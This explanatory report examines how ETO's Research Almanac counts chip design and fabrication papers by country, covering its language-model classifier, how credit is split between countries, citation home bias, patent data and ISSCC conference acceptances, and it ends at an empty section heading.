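# Chip design and fabrication research output by country

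## How the Research Almanac counts chip papers

The Research Almanac is a free online dashboard that counts English-language research papers by topic, country and organization. Semafor's *China catching up to US on chip science, report finds* (2025) opens by reporting that Chinese-affiliated researchers published twice as many papers on chip design and manufacture as their American counterparts between 2018 and 2023. That figure seems to put China ahead, although the headline describes it as catching up. Which description the data support depends on what is counted.

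A chip is a small piece of semiconductor, usually silicon, that carries an electronic circuit. Chip design means deciding what the circuit should do and how to lay out its transistors and wires. In chip fabrication, machines deposit thin layers on a silicon wafer, print patterns on them with light, etch away what the pattern leaves exposed, and repeat the cycle many times. Research on either can be a long way from a product. Stanford Emerging Technology Review's *Semiconductors* (2026) lists a broad range of advances, from fabrication and memory to links that carry data as light.

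The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO) runs the Almanac. ETO is a project of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research centre in Georgetown University's Walsh School of Foreign Service. ETO launched the Almanac in May 2023 with topics in artificial intelligence and added chips at the end of 2024. It uses a classifier, a program that sorts papers by topic, to identify the chip papers. ETO's *New features* gives three reasons for using one: catalogues sort papers by traditional discipline, keyword searches miss papers that use other words, and an expert can read dozens of papers but not millions.

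### From article to chip paper

Suppose two researchers at the University of Texas and one at the University of Tokyo write a paper on a new transistor, post it on the preprint server arXiv in 2021 and publish it in a conference volume in 2022. The paper first has to enter the Merged Academic Corpus, the database behind the Almanac. According to ETO's *Documentation* for the corpus, it holds over 280 million articles from five sources: The Lens, arXiv, Papers with Code, Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex, a large open catalogue of scholarly work. The merged database is private because of licence restrictions.

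The transistor paper will probably appear more than once, so ETO next removes duplicates. It merges two records if they share two of these four items: title, abstract, reference list and DOI (the permanent identifier that publishers attach to a paper). One of those items is enough if the year or the authors' surnames also match. ETO also merges records from the same year whose titles and abstracts are almost identical. The paper's preprint and conference version share a title and three surnames, so ETO merges them and dates the article 2021, the earlier of the two years. Merging is less reliable for records with little information.

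The classifier then processes only papers that date from 2010 or later, have an English title or abstract, and have chemistry, engineering, physics or materials science among their three highest-scoring general subjects, out of 19. Software scores each subject by turning the paper and Wikipedia's text on that subject into strings of numbers and measuring how close the two are.

Surprisingly for a topic that includes chip design, computer science is not one of those four fields. The effect is probably modest, because a paper on processor architecture still passes the filter if engineering ranks second or third, and CSET's data scientists found that computer science and engineering lie close together in this scoring. But the losses may differ by country. According to official US statistics in *Discovery* (2026), from the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics (NCSES), engineering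 is the largest field in China's research output, at 27%, while computer and information sciences is the largest in India's, at 30%. A filter that includes engineering but not computer science would therefore, if anything, undercount India more than China.

Papers that pass go to a language model, which ETO names as Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google model from 2024. ETO first prompts the model to summarize the title and abstract in one sentence covering the motivation, the problem and the methods. It then prompts the model to label that summary as relevant to chip design and fabrication, to the development of large language models, or to neither. The label is based only on the summary, so details left out of the summary cannot affect it. The model has very little to summarize for some papers, because an English title is enough to qualify and 51% of all records in the corpus have no abstract in any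 language.

### How often the label is right

This method is "zero-shot", meaning that the model follows instructions without first training on labelled examples. It saves much expert time but makes a check against human judgement more necessary. In *Identifying Emerging Technologies in Research*, Aiken, Dunham and colleagues (2024) labelled a random sample of papers by hand and compared their labels with the model's. Precision, the share of papers labelled as chip papers that really are chip papers, was 0.86. Recall, the share of real chip papers that receive the label, was 0.73. The F1 score, which combines the two as 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), was 0.79.

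Run over the whole corpus, the classifier labelled 1,198,381 papers published since 2010. The two rates allow a correction:

true chip papers ≈ labelled papers × precision ÷ recall = 1,198,381 × 0.86 ÷ 0.73 ≈ 1.41 million

The classifier correctly labelled about 1.03 million papers as chip papers and wrongly labelled about 168,000 others. It also missed about 380,000 chip papers. These errors partly cancel, leaving the raw total about 15% too low.

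The correction is only as accurate as the hand labels it relies on. Aiken and colleagues give neither a sample size nor a margin of error for the 1.41 million figure in their brief. Some papers also have no clearly correct label because, as ETO acknowledges, emerging topics have fuzzy boundaries. When ETO's researchers independently labelled 256 papers for a different topic, AI safety, they agreed on 75% of them.

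If the classifier undercounts every country's papers by the same proportion, each country's share is still correct, so a total that is 15% too low doesn't by itself distort comparisons between countries. A country's labelled papers equal its true chip papers × recall ÷ precision, using that country's own recall and precision, so the shares are correct only if recall ÷ precision is the same for every country.

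The model can distort comparisons between countries even if its error rates are the same for each. Suppose two countries each have 100,000 papers that pass the subject filter, of which 10,000 are chip papers in the first country and 2,000 in the second. If the model finds 73% of the chip papers and wrongly labels 1% of the others, the first country gets 7,300 + 900 = 8,200 labelled papers and the second gets 1,460 + 980 = 2,440. The true ratio of five to one becomes 3.4 to one because the second country has more papers on other physics and chemistry that the model can mislabel.

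Random mistakes add noise, but a language model may also consistently misjudge certain topics or do worse with certain styles of writing, as *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) describes. Both problems could bias comparisons between countries, because researchers in different countries write different English and favour different subfields. Some of those subfields are on the border of chip research. Several of the most-cited papers in the chip category concern two-dimensional materials such as graphene, according to ETO's *The state of global chip research*. A model that tends to count materials science as chip research will inflate the counts for countries that do a lot of it. The standard correction does not fix this. In *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026), which deals with rule-breaking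 posts online, a similar correction removes the bias completely when the error rates are known, but becomes inaccurate when errors are more common in some kinds of content than in others.

The CSET brief by Aiken and colleagues gives one precision figure and one recall figure for the whole chip topic, with no breakdown by country, so we can only assume that error rates are similar across countries. Outsiders could check this assumption, because ETO's *Documentation* for a companion dataset describes a public file that attaches the chip label to works in OpenAlex. A few hundred hand-labelled papers from each of the main countries would provide much of the evidence needed.

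### Which country gets the paper

Once the transistor paper has its label, the Almanac assigns it to a country based on the organizations its authors list on the paper, regardless of their nationality. ETO's *Documentation* for the Almanac gives the example of a professor raised in Chicago who counts for the United States while she works at the University of Texas and for Japan after she moves to Tokyo. "Country" means any territory with its own code in the international standard list, so papers from Taiwan and Hong Kong, which have their own codes, can appear separately from China's.

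The Almanac uses whole counting, which counts a paper once for every country with at least one author on it. The main alternative, fractional counting, splits each paper among countries so that the shares add up to one. NCSES splits papers in proportion to the number of authors from each country. Here is how the two methods count ETO's three example papers.

| Authors of the paper | Whole: United States | Whole: Japan | Fractional: United States | Fractional: Japan |
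|---|---|---|---|---|
| One from Texas | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| One from Texas, one from Tokyo | 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Two from Texas, one from Tokyo | 1 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| Total | 3 | 2 | 2.17 | 0.83 |

Under whole counting, the three papers produce five credits, three for the United States and two for Japan, so their shares are 100% and 67%. Under fractional counting, the shares are 72% and 28%.

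Whole and fractional counting are both valid. CSET's *Studying Tech Competition through Research Output* explains that CSET gives full credit because nobody outside a team can see how much each coauthor contributed. One interpretation, which appears in *A review of the literature on citation impact indicators* (2015), is that whole counting measures participation and fractional counting measures contribution.

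The choice between whole and fractional counting can change which country ranks first. Singh, Arora and colleagues (2020), in *India's rank and global share in scientific research*, applied both methods to American government data on science and engineering papers from 2016. The United States led China by 541,080 papers to 483,862 under whole counting, but China led by 438,349 to 427,265 under fractional counting. Switching to fractional counting also moved India from fifth to third and Britain from third to sixth. The rankings changed because some countries collaborate across borders more than others. Foreign coauthors appeared on 37% of American papers and 20% of Chinese ones, so splitting the credit cut the American total by 21% and the Chinese total by only 9%. If chip research has a similar pattern of collaboration, the Almanac's method makes the United States look stronger against China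 than a fractional count would.

### Top-cited papers

The number of papers is a poor measure of quality, so the Almanac has a switch that restricts the tables to top-cited papers, the 10% of chip papers from each publication year with the most citations. Ranking within a year matters because older papers have had longer to collect citations. Chip papers are compared only with each other. ETO also calculates a citation percentile that ranks each article against everything published that year in any field, but the totals show that the Almanac does not use it here. The percentages on ETO's *Chip design and fabrication* page, which date from after the corpus was revised in October 2025, imply about 95,000 chip papers for 2019–2024, of which about 9,400, or roughly a tenth, are top-cited.

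The Almanac counts a citation only if the citing paper is also in the corpus. A paper cited mainly in Chinese-language journals will therefore look less influential than it is.

The method of crediting countries probably matters more here than in the full count, because papers with authors in several countries attract more citations. CSET found that 33% of China's internationally coauthored papers from 2010 to 2022, across all fields, were highly cited, compared with 10% of its other papers. Among the world's most-cited papers, fractional counting lowers the American figure more than the Chinese one, according to *A discussion of measuring the top-1 percent most-highly cited publications* (2022).

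Such choices can affect which country comes out ahead. CSET compared its results with those of the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, a think tank that uses fractional credit. For highly cited papers on machine learning from 2018 to 2022, CSET had the United States ahead and the institute had China ahead. The two also used different databases, methods of finding the papers and citation rankings, so the counting method cannot explain the whole difference.

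### What the counts leave out

The largest gap is research in Chinese. Chinese-language journals in the natural sciences published about 997,300 citable articles in 2023, while Chinese researchers published about 728,700 in the journals of the Science Citation Index, the main international list, according to figures in *Beyond openness* (Zhang, Cao and colleagues, 2025). CSET's corpus once covered much more of this work. According to CSET's *Counting AI Research*, in 2022 the corpus included the China National Knowledge Infrastructure (CNKI), China's largest database of academic publications. In 2023, new Chinese oversight rules led CNKI to suspend foreign downloads of dissertations, conference proceedings, patents and statistics. *The Joint Statement on CNKI Suspension* (2023) protested this. ETO reports that it and many other organizations outside China can no longer access the Chinese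 sources it used before.

OpenAlex also lacks most articles from core Chinese journals. Zhang and colleagues checked it against a standard list of 1,987 of these journals and found that it included 37% of the journals and 24% of the articles within those. For industrial technology, the category closest to chips, the figures were 34% and 27%. These suggest that OpenAlex holds roughly one in eleven articles in that category, if the missing journals are about as large as the included ones.

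The English-only rule also admits Chinese-language articles that have an English abstract. Zheng, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding discrepancies in the coverage of OpenAlex*, sampled papers that OpenAlex had taken from CNKI and marked as English, and found that 99% were in Chinese. Papers from CNKI made up 60% to 70% of China's output in OpenAlex between 2003 and 2011, about 35% in 2014 and almost nothing by 2016. The 1.2 million chip papers since 2010 therefore probably include a fair number of Chinese-language ones from the early years, and a chart that started in 2010 could show a fall in Chinese research that didn't happen. Counts that begin in 2018 or 2019 avoid this problem. Zheng and colleagues found that from 2016 onwards, China's English-language output in OpenAlex almost matches the totals in the two big commercial databases, Web of Science and Scopus.

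The Almanac does not count unpublished work from any country. Companies and armed forces have good reasons to keep results secret, and ETO warns that this omission matters especially for chips because so much of the work happens in industry. Some of this work appears in patents, but the Almanac does not count those either.

Other papers in the corpus have no country assigned. About 21% of its articles have no author information, and 28% of its distinct organizations have no known location. The gap is larger in OpenAlex, where country information exists for 56% of works, according to *Global Science Sustains U.S. Innovation* (2026). Papers without a country still count towards the Almanac's world total, which lowers every national share, while whole counting raises shares, so the column is unlikely to add up to 100%. Missing data may lower China's share more than other countries' shares. Zheng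 and colleagues cite an earlier analysis in which missing affiliations left Chinese institutions notably underrepresented.

ETO's rule of thumb is that data for the latest two years may be materially incomplete, because its sources supply some papers late. ETO adds these papers to the counts for earlier years as they arrive. A decline at the end of a chart may therefore mean that researchers published less, or that some papers were still missing when ETO drew the chart.

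## What the paper counts show for each country

The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO) has published two sets of country figures for chip papers, and they disagree. ETO based its March 2025 analysis on the 2018–2023 figures. Pandey's *Global Trends on Chip Design and Fabrication-Related Research* copied the full tables of those figures, which ETO has since replaced. ETO's chip page now shows the 2019–2024 figures. The home page of ETO's *Research Almanac* gives 11 August 2026 as the date of its last update.

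| Country | Papers 2018–2023 | Share | Growth | Papers 2019–2024 | Share | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 160,852 | 34% | +41% | 20,786 | 22% | −25% |
| United States | 71,688 | 15% | −17% | 12,187 | 13% | −53% |
| India | 39,709 | 8% | +26% | 11,906 | 12% | −60% |
| Japan | 30,401 | 6% | −17% | 5,264 | 5% | −58% |
| South Korea | 28,345 | 6% | +6% | 3,188 | 3% | −55% |
| Germany | 25,411 | 5% | −4% | 3,876 | 4% | −49% |
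| United Kingdom | 17,557 | 4% | −9% | 2,537 | 3% | −50% |
| France | 16,130 | 3% | −18% | 2,451 | 3% | −66% |
| Russia | 14,381 | 3% | −21% | 4,310 | 5% | −77% |
| World | about 475,000 | | +8% | about 95,000 | | |

The world total for 2019–2024 is about 80% lower than for 2018–2023, even though the two periods share five of their six years. A fall in publishing cannot explain the drop. The 2018–2023 total averages about 79,000 papers a year, so removing 2018 should leave roughly 400,000 even if no chip papers were published in 2024.

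The counts also fell unevenly. South Korea's new count is 11% of its old one, China's is 13%, and the United States' is 17%, but India's and Russia's are each 30%. As a result, India now almost ties with the United States, whereas it had little more than half as many papers in the 2018–2023 figures. Taiwan, which ranked tenth in those figures with 14,202 papers, has dropped out of the top ten, and Italy is now tenth with 2,023.

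### Which findings of March 2025 still hold

ETO reported in March 2025 that China published more chip papers than the next three countries combined. That was true of the 2018–2023 figures, in which China had 160,852 papers and the United States, India and Japan had a combined 141,798. In the 2019–2024 figures, those three countries have 29,357 papers to China's 20,786, and the United States and India together have more than China. China had 2.2 times as many papers as the United States in the earlier figures and has 1.7 times as many in the later ones.

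ETO also found that most of the recent growth came from China and India. The current figures show a decline for every country in the top ten, and India's is steeper than America's. Nine of the ten most prolific organizations were Chinese in the 2018–2023 figures, compared with seven now. The other three are France's Centre National de la Recherche Scientifique, the Russian Academy of Sciences and IMEC, a Belgian research centre that specializes in chips. China still publishes the most chip papers of any country, and the Chinese Academy of Sciences still publishes the most of any organization.

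The largest change is among top-cited papers. In the 2018–2023 figures, half had an author at a Chinese organization and 22% had one at an American organization. South Korea and Germany were a distant third and fourth. The United States and China now have 18% each, and India is close behind.

| Country | Top-cited papers 2019–2024 | Share of all top-cited papers | Share of the country's own papers that are top-cited |
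|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1,719 | 18% | 14.1% |
| China | 1,679 | 18% | 8.1% |
| India | 1,495 | 16% | 12.6% |
| Japan | 563 | 6% | 10.7% |
| Germany | 507 | 5% | 13.1% |
| South Korea | 457 | 5% | 14.3% |
| United Kingdom | 344 | 4% | 13.6% |
| Italy | 283 | 3% | 14.0% |
| France | 252 | 3% | 10.3% |

The last column would be 10% for the world as a whole, by definition. Chinese and American papers used to have nearly the same rate. According to Pandey, China had 23,520 top-cited papers in the 2018–2023 figures, or 14.6% of its total. America's 22% share implies about 10,400, or 14.5% of its total. The American rate has hardly changed since, while the Chinese rate has fallen below the world average.

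China's leading institutions have a much higher share of top-cited papers than the country as a whole. In the 2019–2024 figures, top-cited papers make up 21% of the Chinese Academy of Sciences' output and 32% of Tsinghua University's, which is close to IMEC's 34%. The low national rate must come from the many less prominent Chinese organizations.

Chinese papers now average 2.5 citations and American papers 3.9, down from 14.8 and 17.6 in the 2018–2023 figures. Without the most-cited tenth of papers, both countries average about 1.1, so almost all of the American advantage comes from that tenth. A paper probably needs only a few citations to enter the top tenth, and a handful from the authors' own colleagues could be enough.

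The database still records many citations for papers on other topics. The Emerging Technology Observatory's *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac* (2026) reports that top-cited papers on autonomy, a topic that includes self-driving cars, average 143 citations for American authors and 120 for Chinese ones. AI papers attract more citations than most, but top-cited chip papers average only 21 for American authors and 18.8 for Chinese ones. The most likely explanation is that many of the most-cited chip papers are no longer counted.

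### Why the counts fell

ETO's *Announcing MAC and Tool Updates*, dated 16 October 2025, describes three changes to the Merged Academic Corpus (MAC):

- ETO built its own system for matching authors to organizations, which added more than 3.5 million country affiliations and 3 million organization affiliations.
- It updated the model that sorts papers into research fields.
- It removed Web of Science, and with it about 7% of the publications in the corpus.

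Aiken and colleagues listed six source databases in December 2024, and ETO's current documentation lists the same ones except Web of Science, which confirms that it was removed.

ETO warned that some counts had fallen because of corrected affiliations. It also checked the effect of losing Web of Science and found that the loss was fairly uniform across regions and fields and had no notable effect on totals. Neither that post nor the 2026 announcement of the new data mentions the fall in chip papers.

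As ETO describes them, two of the three changes cannot explain the fall. Corrected affiliations move papers between countries but do not change the world total, because the Almanac also counts papers that have no country. A 7% loss, if spread evenly, is too small because it would still leave about 442,000 papers. The field model is a more likely explanation, because it determines which papers pass the subject filter and reach the chip classifier. ETO does not report how the update affected that filter, so the rest of this explanation is inference.

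ETO labels papers on large language models with the same model and prompts as chip papers, but it selects the candidates with an AI classifier instead of the subject filter. Aiken and colleagues counted 58,764 papers on large language models since 2010, and the Almanac now has more than 130,000 for 2019–2024 alone. The field is growing very fast, but its count probably wouldn't have doubled if the labelling had failed in general. Something specific to chip papers probably went wrong or was changed by design, and the subject filter could be the cause.

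Missing abstracts are another possible explanation. Web of Science may have supplied abstracts for papers that remain in the corpus through other sources. Without those abstracts, the model would probably identify fewer chip papers. The count of language model papers would fall less, because so many of them are on arXiv, where abstracts are free to use.

Outsiders could test both explanations with ETO's public file of labels for OpenAlex. In that file, a paper's entry is "true" if the model labelled it as chip research, "false" if the model rejected it, and empty if the model never processed it. Anyone with copies from before and after October 2025 could look up the papers that lost their label. A change from "true" to empty would be evidence for the filter explanation, and a change to "false" would be evidence for the summaries explanation.

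An additional problem probably affects the count for the Chinese Academy of Sciences, which fell 95%, from 14,387 papers to 748, compared with 87% for China as a whole. The academy is a network of more than a hundred institutes, and according to ETO's documentation, the corpus does not group such institutes under their parent organization. If the new matching system credits more papers to individual institutes, the academy's total would fall even if its researchers published as much as before.

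### Declines between 2019 and 2024

The growth rates now on the Almanac's chip page suggest that chip research is collapsing almost everywhere. Combined with the older figures, they imply that the collapse happened in a single year. If China's 41% rise and America's 17% fall between 2018 and 2023 were steady, the newer rates can also be right only if output in 2024 alone fell by about 43% in China, 45% in the United States and 67% in India.

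The counts probably miss a larger share of papers from the later years than from the earlier ones, since researchers in all three countries are unlikely to have abandoned the subject at once. Delays in the data may explain some of this, but ETO's warning covers only the most recent two years, so it hardly applied to 2024 by August 2026.

Comparing two countries is safer than reading either trend alone if the missing papers affect both equally. Between 2018 and 2023, Chinese output rose by 70% relative to American output (1.41 ÷ 0.83 = 1.70). Between 2019 and 2024, it rose by 60% (0.75 ÷ 0.47 = 1.60). China was gaining on the United States at a similar pace in both sets of figures, so this is one of the more reliable results in the Almanac. India's progress is much less certain, because its output relative to the United States rose by 52% in the older figures and fell by 15% in the newer ones.

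### What the papers are about

ETO's *Hot topics in chip design and fabrication research* (2025) used the Map of Science, a companion tool that groups papers into nearly 86,000 clusters by how often they cite each other. ETO kept the clusters that had at least 1,000 new papers in five years and a higher proportion of recent papers than at least 75% of clusters. That left 517 clusters, 28 of which contained a lot of chip research.

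Many of those 28 clusters concern possible successors to today's silicon chips, whose transistors cannot keep shrinking once they approach the size of atoms. One theme is neuromorphic computing, which is inspired by the brain and often puts memory and processing in the same place to reduce the time and energy needed to move data. Another is photonics, the use of light to carry data within a computer and between processors.

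The ten most-cited chip papers of 2018–2023 tend to be about materials. Their subjects include two-dimensional materials, which are sheets one or a few atoms thick. Among these are graphene, which is made of carbon; MXenes, which combine a metal with carbon or nitrogen; and transition metal dichalcogenides, which have a layer of metal atoms between two layers of sulphur or a similar element. Some of these sheets could form thinner transistors than silicon allows. But researchers also study MXenes for batteries, so a paper on them may have little to do with chips.

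The 2019–2024 figures may contain less of this materials research. The paper count for the University of Electronic Science and Technology of China fell by 88%, less than the Chinese Academy of Sciences' count, and the university rose from fourth place to second. Southeast University and IMEC, both strong in electronics, entered the top ten, while Nanjing University, Xi'an Jiaotong University and Huazhong University of Science and Technology dropped out. If the updated filter does exclude more materials papers, the smaller count could be closer to what most people mean by chip research. The exclusion would also help explain why China's count of top-cited papers fell so much, since papers on new materials can attract many citations.

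### Citations as a measure of quality

Besides the best work, researchers also cite colleagues, possible referees and people whose talks they have heard, most of whom tend to work in the same country as they do. In *Paper tiger?*, Qiu, Steinwender and Azoulay (2025) traced 202 million citations to 3.75 million articles published between 2000 and 2021 in 461 leading journals across 20 scientific fields. Chinese articles received 57.2% of their citations from China, and American articles 37.1% from the United States.

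Some of this is due to size, because a country with many researchers would cite itself often even if nobody cared about nationality. Qiu and colleagues therefore subtracted the country's share of the world's publications:

home bias = share of citations that come from home − share of the world's publications

China's home bias is 42.3 percentage points (57.2 − 14.9), and the United States' is 15.9 (37.1 − 21.2). Iran and India follow China with 23.2 each. China had the largest home bias of any country in 18 of the 20 fields, and its bias was greatest in chemistry, geoscience and materials science. Neither geographic distance nor language explained the bias.

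Qiu and colleagues then corrected the rankings by scaling home citations down to the level that size alone would predict. A Chinese citation to a Chinese article counts as 0.26 of a citation (14.9 ÷ 57.2). This moves China from second to fourth place in total citations, behind the United States, the United Kingdom and Germany, and cuts its average from 39.7 to 23.0 citations per article.

The study does not cover chip research separately, but its correction allows a rough estimate. If chip papers have the same home bias as science in general, the average citation count for 2018–2023 falls from 14.8 to about 8.5 for China and from 17.6 to about 14.8 for the United States. The gap between the two countries would be wider still if chip papers resemble materials science. Correcting the top-cited shares in this way would require data on who cited each paper.

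The correction assumes that the excess home citations are the error, but a country's home share also rises if foreigners cite it too little. *Who Stands on the Shoulders of Chinese (Scientific) Giants?* (Qiu, Steinwender and Azoulay, 2022) provides evidence of this in chemistry. In the raw data, Chinese articles received half as many citations from the United States as articles from other countries did. The gap was still 28% after controls for research quality.

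Suppose a Chinese article deserves 15 citations from China and 85 from abroad, but foreign researchers cite it only 42 times. Its home share is then 15 ÷ 57, or 26%, instead of 15%. The formula counts the difference as a home bias of 11 points, although Chinese researchers haven't cited the article more than it deserves. The correction would lower the article's score when the score should be raised.

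Both things probably happen. In *Paper tiger?*, Qiu and colleagues report that in countries with a strong home bias, home citations are less likely than foreign ones to come from work on a related topic. This suggests that some home citations are undeserved, though they leave the causes open. The counts show China and the United States tied in top-cited chip papers, but either country could actually be ahead.

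Paper mills are businesses that sell fabricated papers and places on author lists. Their papers add to a country's output and can cite one another, and ETO's documentation describes no step that removes them. The effect on each country's chip papers is unknown, but the 2019–2024 figures are especially vulnerable because when most papers have about one citation, a few fake citations can lift a paper into the top tenth.

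## Patents, selective conferences and expert surveys

Patents, conference papers and expert surveys don't depend on ETO's classifier or on citation counts, so they offer an outside check on the Almanac. Patents also come from different organizations. The Almanac's ten most prolific organizations are all universities or research institutes, but companies filed 89.6% of the international patent applications published in 2025, according to WIPO's *PCT Yearly Review 2026* (2026). WIPO, the World Intellectual Property Organization, is the United Nations agency that runs the international application system.

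### Patents

The Almanac can show how often patents cite papers. A separate ETO product, the *Research and Patent Clusters Dataset*, groups the patents themselves into about 116,000 clusters by citations, wording and technical category, and lists the leading inventors and owners in each. The patent clusters have no country field, so the dataset doesn't rank countries by patents.

WIPO's figures allow a rough one. An applicant who wants protection in several countries can file one international application and decide later which countries to pursue. WIPO published 9,521 of these in the semiconductor field in 2025, 6.1% more than in 2024. It also gives countries a specialization index:

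index = log₁₀ (country's share of semiconductor applications ÷ country's share of all applications)

Japan's index is 0.269, so its share of semiconductor applications is 1.86 times its share of all applications. Japan filed 17.4% of all applications in 2025, which implies that it filed about 32% of semiconductor applications. The same calculation works for the other large filers.

| Country | Share of all international applications, 2025 | Specialization index | Estimated share of semiconductor applications |
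|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | 17.4% | 0.269 | 32% |
| China | 26.7% | 0.050 | 30% |
| United States | 19.1% | −0.037 | 18% |
| South Korea | 9.1% | −0.049 | 8% |
| Germany | 6.0% | −0.179 | 4% |

WIPO does not state the base of the logarithm, but base 10 fits the country shares for other fields in TIPLO's *Trend and comparison between WIPO PCT filings and TIPO invention patent applications*. The index covers applications published in 2025, many of which date from 2024, so Japan and China are too close to rank, though the United States is clearly behind both.

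The semiconductor patent field covers display panels, solar cells and LEDs as well as chips. Among the ten companies with the most international patent applications, only BOE, a Chinese maker of display panels, files mainly in semiconductors.

Taiwan is almost absent from these figures because it does not belong to the treaty behind the system. Semiconductors are the main field for foreign applicants at Taiwan's own patent office. In 2024 the office received 12,307 applications in all fields from Japan, 6,817 from the United States and 3,472 from China, according to TIPLO. Political tension may explain some of China's low figure.

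### Applications, grants and families

Patent rankings also depend on whether they count applications, patent families or grants. If a Japanese company applies to patent a new transistor in Japan, the United States and China, it has three applications but only one patent family, which is all the filings that cover one invention. If Japan and the United States approve the patent and China refuses it, the company has two grants. WIPO also counts the family as "foreign-oriented" because it includes a filing outside the company's home country.

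For all technologies combined, different countries lead on these measures. The figures come from WIPO's review and its *World Intellectual Property Indicators 2025* (2025), and the latest application figures come from Xinhua's *Global patent filings hit record high in 2025, China leads* (2026).

| Measure, all technologies | China | United States | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applications, 2025 | 1.9 million | 489,766 | 466,301 |
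| Grants, 2024 | 1,013,820 | 279,368 | 266,685 |
| International applications, 2025 | 73,718 | 52,617 | 47,922 |
| Families with a filing abroad, 2020–2021 | 99,179 | 165,570 | 144,417 |

China has almost four times as many patent applications as the United States but only 60% as many patent families with a filing abroad. In 2024, 93% of Chinese applications went to China's patent office, while 54% of American applications went to the American one. Companies that file abroad have to pay fees, lawyers and often translators in each country, so they tend to do it only for their more valuable inventions.

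Counting only those families has its own bias against companies that make and sell everything in China, because they gain little from a foreign patent. The figures are also the oldest in the table. China's international applications rose by 5.3% in 2025 while America's fell by 3%, so China has probably narrowed the gap since 2021.

Granted patents have at least passed an examination, but WIPO warns that the number of grants also depends on a patent office's capacity and delays. Some counts add utility models, a cheaper and usually shorter form of protection. WIPO's *Patents highlights* reports these separately, so a total that includes them can't be compared with the table.

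### What companies keep secret

Patents leave out much of what chip makers know. A rival can buy a chip, cut it open and study its circuits and transistors under a microscope. A patent protects a circuit better than secrecy does, because the patent's owner can examine competitors' chips for copying.

Fabrication is different because the gas mixture, temperature and timing of each step leave few traces in the finished chip. If a company patented such a recipe, competitors could read it and use it in their own factories, and the company might never find out. Secrecy has risks too, since an employee may take the recipe to a competitor or another company may discover it independently. But a secret does not expire after 20 years, as a patent does, and some recipes change too often to be worth patenting.

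Companies have similar reasons to limit what they publish. According to Asia Times, TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips, published 611 chip papers in 2018–2023, about 0.1% of the world total. Samsung published 1,940 and Intel 951. Paper and patent counts are both likely to understate the capabilities of countries whose main strength is running factories.

### Selective conferences

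Engineers present much of the leading work on chips at three annual conferences, where expert committees choose the papers. Acceptance is a sign of quality that doesn't depend on later citations.

The International Solid-State Circuits Conference (ISSCC) takes papers on circuits and on complete systems on a chip. In its *Topics of Interest*, ISSCC asks for innovation, such as a new circuit architecture, and for significance, such as use in a high-volume product. The International Electron Devices Meeting (IEDM) concentrates on transistors, memory cells and other devices, including their physics and manufacture. The VLSI (very-large-scale integration) Symposium covers both circuits and manufacturing technology. The highlights in its *2026 VLSI Technical Tipsheet* (2026) include a Samsung design that stacks transistors to save space.

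*Who is developing the chips of the future?* (2021), by the German think tank Interface (then called Stiftung Neue Verantwortung), counted papers at all three conferences from 1995 to 2020. It used whole counting, as the Almanac does. American organizations contributed to more than 40% of the papers on average. Japan's share fell from almost 40% in 1995 to less than 10% in 2020. China had three papers in 2005, and its share rose to about 4% in 2015 and 10% in 2020, when it overtook Japan. Almost half of China's papers had European or American coauthors.

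China now has a large lead at ISSCC. It had 92 papers at the 2025 conference and 96 in 2026, almost 39% of the total, according to the recruitment site Academic Jobs. Chuang and Hsiao report in *China submits 96 papers to top chip design conference* that the 2026 figure was nearly double those of the United States and South Korea.

The lead has since grown. The committee accepted 279 papers for the February 2027 conference, according to Newtalk's *2027國際固態電路研討會 台灣10篇論文入選* (2026). China, including Hong Kong and Macau, has 124 of them, the United States 49, South Korea 45, Japan 12 and Taiwan 10.

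China leads in accepted papers because it submits far more, and its acceptance rate is no higher than everyone else's. It submitted 460 of the 1,029 papers for ISSCC 2027, according to DIGITIMES's *ISSCC 2027台灣10篇論文入選 NVIDIA高速LPU將引領風騷* (2026). If that number includes Hong Kong and Macau, the acceptance rate was 27.0% for China (124 ÷ 460) and 27.2% for everyone else (155 ÷ 569). If it excludes them, China's rate was lower. Taiwan's was 17%, with 10 of 58 papers accepted.

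An average acceptance rate is a good result at a conference as selective as ISSCC. In the Almanac's 2019–2024 figures, Chinese papers are less likely than the world average to be top-cited, but the Chinese teams that submit to ISSCC are accepted about as often as their competitors. These teams are probably among the country's best, so the two findings are compatible.

Chinese companies as well as universities are taking part. Huawei and ChangXin Memory Technologies will present memory research in 2027 alongside South Korean market leaders Samsung and SK Hynix, according to Yicai Global's *Huawei, CXMT Challenge South Korean Rivals in Advanced Memory Chip Research* (2026).

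ISSCC papers are mainly evidence about circuit design. A team can get a paper accepted with a clever circuit on an older process node, or with a chip that a foreign factory made for it. IEDM papers would be better evidence about fabrication, but Interface's counts stop in 2020.

### The Australian tracker

The Australian Strategic Policy Institute's Critical Technology Tracker ranks countries by their share of the most-cited 10% of papers in each technology. ITIF's *How China Is Outperforming the United States in Critical Technologies* summarizes an edition that covers 64 technologies. China leads in 57 of them, including chip design and fabrication, and the United States leads in the other seven.

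ASPI also identifies 43 technologies with a high or medium risk of a Chinese monopoly. It bases the rating on how many of the top ten institutions are Chinese and how far China leads the next country. Chip design and fabrication is not on the list, which suggests China's lead is smaller or less concentrated than in most other technologies. Two related technologies are on the list at medium risk: wide-bandgap semiconductors, which are useful in power electronics, and AI algorithms and hardware accelerators.

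The Almanac also uses the most-cited 10% of papers, but its current figures show the two countries about level. Its result differs from ASPI's partly because ASPI uses fractional counting. If fractional counting lowered the Almanac's totals by the same proportions as it lowered those for all sciences in the data from Singh and colleagues, top-cited papers would fall from 1,719 to about 1,360 for the United States and from 1,679 to about 1,520 for China, giving China a lead of about 12%.

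ASPI also selects papers differently from the other project, by searching Web of Science for keywords. Both projects rank papers by citations, so Chinese researchers' strong tendency to cite work from China could inflate the country's position in either one.

### The South Korean expert survey

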